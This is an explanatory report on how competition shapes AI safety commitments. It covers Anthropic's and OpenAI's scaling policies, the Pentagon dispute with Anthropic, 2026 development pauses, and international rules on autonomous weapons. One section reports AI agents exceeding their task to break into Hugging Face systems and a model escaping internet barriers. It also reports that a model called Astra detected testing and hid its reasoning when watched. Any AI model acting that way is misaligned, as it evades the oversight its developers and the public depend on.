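The old policy may also have encouraged Anthropic to understate risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that declaring that a threshold had been crossed could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new version, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments.

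Critics reply that the change damages trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when that would be dangerous. The value of such a promise depends on others believing that the company will keep it when that becomes hard. Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the capability levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep, so rivals and regulators have less reason to rely on its next one.

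Anthropic's own explanation is direct evidence that competition led the company to weaken a safety commitment, but it doesn't show that any particular model became less safe. Version 3.0 also added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and Anthropic said it would maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still includes an appendix on competitors.

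### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own safeguards partly dependent on what its rivals did. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the model has "Critical" capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

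OpenAI set four conditions for making such an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause makes the most sense if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 out of 100 attempts to use a model for hacking, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 40. Hackers would probably choose the rival's model, so lowering OpenAI's figure to 80 might do little extra harm. But if the rival later raised its figure to 95, OpenAI's model would be the easier one to misuse. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should then restore its safeguards.

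Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) treats the clause as a sign that companies have written competitive pressure into their own rules. She argues that every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first.

On paper, OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival releases a risky system, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse when a rival is merely catching up. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so outsiders would know when it had used the clause. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

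### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected Hegseth's demand to remove these limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

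Anthropic doesn't oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes Amodei as saying they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI is not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

At the end of February, three days after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The US government normally uses this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

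OpenAI's limits looked similar, and included a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But OpenAI promised to keep a person in the loop only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it. Transformer points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't prohibit them. If Pentagon policy required less human control in future, OpenAI's limit might weaken. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not change by itself.

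OpenAI also relies on providing its models only through data centres to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. It reasons that such a weapon needs a model on board because it can't depend on a connection. Anthropic rejects this distinction. A drone can stay connected to a data centre for much of its flight, and a model there could do most of the target selection before a small program on the drone completes the attack. A source told The Verge that OpenAI's monitoring software couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to strike. Since OpenAI has not published the full contract, outsiders can't tell how strong its limits are.

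The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of them. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

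On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic had no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

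In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This complaint is broader than the original dispute, which centred on two uses. But the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

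The dispute shows how a competitor can make it easier for a customer to punish a company for its limits. Because OpenAI was ready to sign, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without losing access to leading AI models. The appeals court's ruling also makes such limits riskier for any other company that sells to the Pentagon. But the dispute is weaker evidence that competition made a company loosen its limits. Anthropic kept its own, and public accounts don't show whether OpenAI would have demanded stricter terms had it been the only possible supplier.

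Much of the pressure also came from government power rather than the market. An ordinary customer who disliked Anthropic's terms could buy from someone else but could not tell other companies to do the same. The contract was worth only about 1.2% of Anthropic's $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business.

Within a week, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and kept two limits on military use at considerable cost. One explanation is that losing the Pentagon as a customer did not stop Anthropic from building better models, whereas a long pause might have left it behind its competitors. If so, competition puts more pressure on commitments that slow development than on those that cost a company a particular sale.

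### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Anthropic then found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests. In September, an OpenAI model in training got past barriers meant to keep it off the internet.

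Both companies held back some of their work in the following months:

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security requirements | Until the work met them |
| August | OpenAI | Some training to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | A few weeks |
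| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold in mid-November |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at flagging misuse |

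Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions on Astra. Anthropic announced its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes Amodei, covers Anthropic's November measures.

These decisions are evidence that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping. They were costly, and no law appears to have required them. But the incidents gave the companies commercial reasons to be careful, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or stricter regulation. OpenAI said its August changes were not only a response to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said no safety or security incident had caused the six-week delay, so that delay is better evidence that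 a company will slow down as a precaution.

OpenAI also changed how it supervises its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them whenever they are used internally with access to tools. IT之家 reports that a new "control room" can stop the models' output within 35 seconds of an order. This improves oversight if someone notices a problem in time to give the order, but an agent could do serious damage in its first minute, before anyone reacts.

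OpenAI was less cautious with Astra, which it released after the people testing it told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Rodriguez reports that the testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

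### Calls to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, such as ways to check that everyone complies, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

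The signatories see the pressure from inside their companies, so their testimony is some evidence of it. But it doesn't measure how much faster or less carefully the companies work because of rivals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company should let outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's and freedom to publish most of their findings.
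- Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked growth in capability, with exemptions from competition law if necessary.
- Governments should seek a global agreement that includes China and addresses the risk of secret cheating.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The other two require rivals to act as well, which fits its argument that a unilateral pause could backfire. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as showing that it did not intend to take those two steps alone. He says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

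Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a collective slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example suggests that a company will delay a model when it knows of a problem, but it is a weaker answer to Amodei's worry that models could improve too quickly for anyone to find the problems.

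On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race.

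According to Nathan Calvin, a critic, Anthropic said after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place". He also cited its huge purchases of computing power as signs that it was racing. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei responded by listing costly choices, including the delay of a model called Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Both accounts can be true, because a company can give up some sales for safety while spending heavily to stay ahead.

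In late November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that any newly trained model that advances the frontier should wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exception for safety research.

This rule limits how soon a company can hand its own research to a new AI system. Anthropic adopted it while competing closely with OpenAI and Google, but the proposed legal minimum delay is at least four times as long as the one in Anthropic's rule. The difference may indicate how long Anthropic thinks it can wait while its rivals are free to continue. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, suspects another motive, arguing that rules of this kind let the leading companies shut out newcomers.

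### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in August and 11 days in September took up only 25 days, or about 7% of a year. Each pause also covered only some of the company's work. Researchers could still analyse earlier results, and OpenAI could use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

Anthropic's delay could matter more, because six weeks is almost a quarter of the six-month period in which its newest models earn most of its revenue. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay, and it may make up some of the lost time if better security prevents a longer interruption later. How much time it loses won't be clear until it has trained and released its next model.

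OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, but it doesn't say by how much. Release dates are also an imperfect measure of progress, because a company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally, perhaps to help build the next one. To measure the effect of a pause, an outside evaluator would need to know what the company's unreleased models could do before and after the pause.

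AI development continued across the industry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI had announced its pauses in August and September, so Google's releases are some evidence that rivals don't slow down when one company does. But Google had probably planned them long beforehand, and they came too early to be a response to the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November.

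Investors might also push a company to shorten its next pause. Anthropic's founders have some protection from this pressure, because together they control a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. An extension while Google and OpenAI were releasing better models would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

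## Rules on human control and the states that resist them

Anthropic's case against a unilateral pause would be much weaker if its rivals had to follow the same rule. Governments can impose such rules on companies and can agree by treaty to apply them to their armies. Existing rules on human control vary widely in what they require and whom they cover.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

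The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the rewrite, points out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or, contrary to a common belief, require a person in the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) takes the same approach.

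Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase refers to human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. For example, a commander might check that a stretch of coast has no civilian boats, then release a drone to hunt landing craft there for an hour. That could satisfy the rule even if nobody saw the targets before the drone hit them.

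Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Under this rule, a drone with no radio, like Russia's later V2Us, would have to end its own attack at those limits because it couldn't get input. The Pentagon must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

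Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first review and its head of acquisition for the second. The rules would apply roughly as follows:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
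|---|---|---|
| A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone, after an update that lets it find trucks by itself | Yes | The update makes it autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew supervises | No | The directive exempts supervised local defence against objects |
| A similar gun that fires at people | Yes | That exemption does not cover human targets |
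| An autonomous jammer that disables equipment without lethal force | No | The directive exempts such systems |
| A cyber weapon | No | The directive does not apply |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Probably not | The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems |

The last row means the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons probably doesn't cover Maven, the software staff used to prepare the attack on Iran. The policy might cover Maven if the Pentagon accepted the argument in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that targeting software is itself a weapon system.

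Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions for leaving the required level of judgement unclear. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a rule strict enough for an attack on a town could leave a ship defenceless against a fast missile. A more serious weakness is that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes. Officials are most likely to see an urgent need when an enemy is gaining an advantage, which is also when competition puts the most pressure on human control.

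The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. The clearest change in 2026 was to the targeting doctrine, which now includes a warning that the US military may have to adopt completely autonomous systems. The doctrine doesn't cancel the directive's reviews, but the Pentagon could rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress because it is department policy, approved by a deputy defence secretary.

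### What the experts agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

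The experts agreed on a working definition based on what a weapon can do. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the designers' purpose doesn't matter. So a drone that can attack by itself would presumably count even if its maker intended an operator to approve each strike.

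In den Bosch also clarified what it means for people to choose a group of targets. A system can fall outside the definition if people have identified the particular formation it attacks, but the definition covers it if they have only named a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which objects to attack. This partly resolves the earlier example of a swarm sent against a tank formation, but once the tanks scatter among other vehicles, the swarm may have to work out again which ones belonged to the formation.

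The elements also require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war, but states can interpret those words very differently. Italy said people could exercise control directly or indirectly, and Turkey said the text did not require constant direct control or create a new legal standard.

The group reached consensus partly by removing disputed language. In den Bosch told delegates that he had deleted a paragraph because some of them rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties (transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted any binding agreement to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

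### A mandate without the word "negotiate"

Support for a stronger agreement is broad. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)). In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution that the ICRC described as a call to negotiate an instrument.

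Such a vote can't force the CCW to act. At least 35 of the 163 states are not parties to the convention, and the rest still need the consent of every other party.

Before the CCW's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

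According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He didn't name them, and press accounts differ:

- The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.
- Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names only the United States and Russia.
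- Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction.

Statements from a preparatory meeting in September are better evidence of some governments' positions, but they don't show what each delegation did on the final night. According to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States was less explicit. It asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, and mentioned the detailed work needed "to develop an instrument" without saying whether it should be binding.

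Other states also had reservations. Turkey had told the experts that their work should not lead to a legally binding agreement, and India favoured further deliberation. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. The evidence for Israel's position comes mainly from press reports and its votes on related issues. In 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5 (United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025)).

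### The objectors' reasons

Russia argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Under that law, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia also says that these weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. India warns against rules that would hinder legitimate research or stigmatise a technology, and notes that states face different threats.

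Critics accept that existing law applies, but the ICRC is concerned that an army can't reliably follow that law with a weapon whose effects it can't predict or limit. Austria adds that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. For example, two governments could both promise "appropriate" human judgement, the word used in the Pentagon's directive, and mean different things.

The claim about reduced harm may be true of some weapons. A drone that recognises a tank could kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. This is a reason to allow such drones, but it doesn't justify rejecting every binding rule. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An anti-tank drone could be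 legal under that proposal if its operators had enough control.

Rivalry gives states another reason to object, because compliance is so hard to verify that a state that obeyed a ban might face an enemy that secretly broke it. Neither Russia nor the United States used this argument in its September statement, and India's remark about different threats came closest to it. Critics often say that the major powers want to stay ahead. This is plausible, but the critics are inferring a motive that the powers did not give as their reason at that meeting.

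The majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need Russia's consent, but Russia wouldn't have to join. China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of both earlier treaties. A new one might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but the states it bound would go on fearing rivals that hadn't joined.

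### The summit in A Coruña

The largest military powers have also declined to sign a voluntary declaration, which can be easier to accept than a treaty. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration with 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

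The declaration, which was not legally binding, affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. It also asked states to share information about their oversight where national security allowed. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a less detailed document.

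The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave rivalry as a reason for the difficulty, saying governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The Netherlands signed anyway, so the dilemma doesn't always stop a state from making at least a voluntary commitment. Delegates also told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign, so the number of signatures can't show how many states stayed out because of military competition.

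### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was relatively easy to make because neither country was known to operate an automated launch system that it would have to give up.

The promise is also narrow, because it covers the decision to launch but not necessarily the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president could still make the final decision based on a false warning that nobody had time to check.

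In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a broader proposal that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, but China did not.

Yet Britain and France had joined the United States in a 2022 promise to keep people in control of critical nuclear decisions. The resolution covered more systems than that promise did and described human control as a step toward eliminating nuclear weapons, so their votes against it don't prove that they had abandoned the promise. A government may accept a limit it sets for itself and reject similar wording from others, especially if the text includes other demands it dislikes.

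The United States and China resumed high-level talks in 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could let one side explain, before the other retaliated, that an attack by its software was an accident. This would help only if the other side's response still depended on people. The channel also wouldn't limit what either country may automate.

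### The European duty to provide oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses whether someone can repay a loan, or controls a safety function in a medical device. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the risk and the situation, the people in charge must be able to:

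- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

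These duties are more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and they address several weaknesses that appeared in the experiments on supervision. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review. A recruiter with one hour to check a program's ranking of 400 applicants would have only nine seconds for each, even if the recruiter were well trained and had full authority to overrule the program. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that was effective oversight, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives them reason to doubt it.

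An EU law postponing the duties for high-risk AI took effect on 27 July, six days before many of them were due to begin, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

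Some software sold during the delay may never have to comply, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

The European Commission cited practical problems as well as competitiveness when it proposed the delay in November 2025. It said that technical standards were late and some national authorities weren't ready. Without a finished standard, a company can't easily prove that its oversight is adequate, and that would be true even if Europe had no rivals. The Commission also presented the proposal as part of a wider effort to cut costs for European businesses and make them more competitive. Earlier that year, executives from dozens of companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause on similar grounds.

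The Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the completion of standards and guidance, with the new dates as the latest possible start. This fits the Commission's explanation that companies lacked the means to comply. The final law uses fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier but delays the duties even if the standards are ready sooner. Neither version removed the oversight duty in Article 14, though competitive pressure may have helped to postpone it.

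### Race talk as an argument against regulation

The US government has cited the race more directly. It called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in an executive order that December it argued that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to beat the country's adversaries. The order targeted AI laws passed by individual states.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules to get ahead in AI. If every country acts on this belief, all end up with fewer safeguards and none keeps its lead.

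Abiri gives three reasons to reject the trade. He argues that leads in AI don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also thinks clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty about legal liability. And he expects weaker rules to harm security, for instance by making it easier to spread disinformation or develop biological weapons. In his view, the belief persists because it suits technology companies that would rather avoid accountability and politicians who prefer a simple story.

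A short lead can also be a reason to oppose rules that slow companies down. If a country is only three months ahead, a rule that delays its companies by four months could put it behind. Even a brief lead might be valuable if a company can use its best model to build the next one faster. A gap in test scores is also a poor measure of military or economic advantage. Companies benefit from claims that countries are in an AI race, but those claims may still be true.

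The best reply to Abiri is that a rule may do little good if it binds only one side, as in Gan's model when one lab slows down alone. A government could reasonably worry that strict domestic rules would move dangerous work to a less careful country. But the same model supports a common rule, so this worry is a reason to seek agreement with rivals rather than give up on regulation.

Many rules don't put domestic companies at such a disadvantage. The EU's oversight duty applies to foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe, so an American hiring program and a French one must meet the same standard there. The French company might still suffer if compliance took up a larger share of its budget, or if it lost sales elsewhere because of features that only Europe required.

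Anyone who uses the race argument against regulation therefore has to specify which rule they mean and estimate how much delay it would cause. A six-month halt in training could plausibly let a rival catch up. Requiring an employer to give its recruiters enough time to reject a program's advice would slow hiring, but it would hardly delay the next generation of AI models. A government that cites competition with China to oppose both kinds of rule needs a separate reason for opposing the second.
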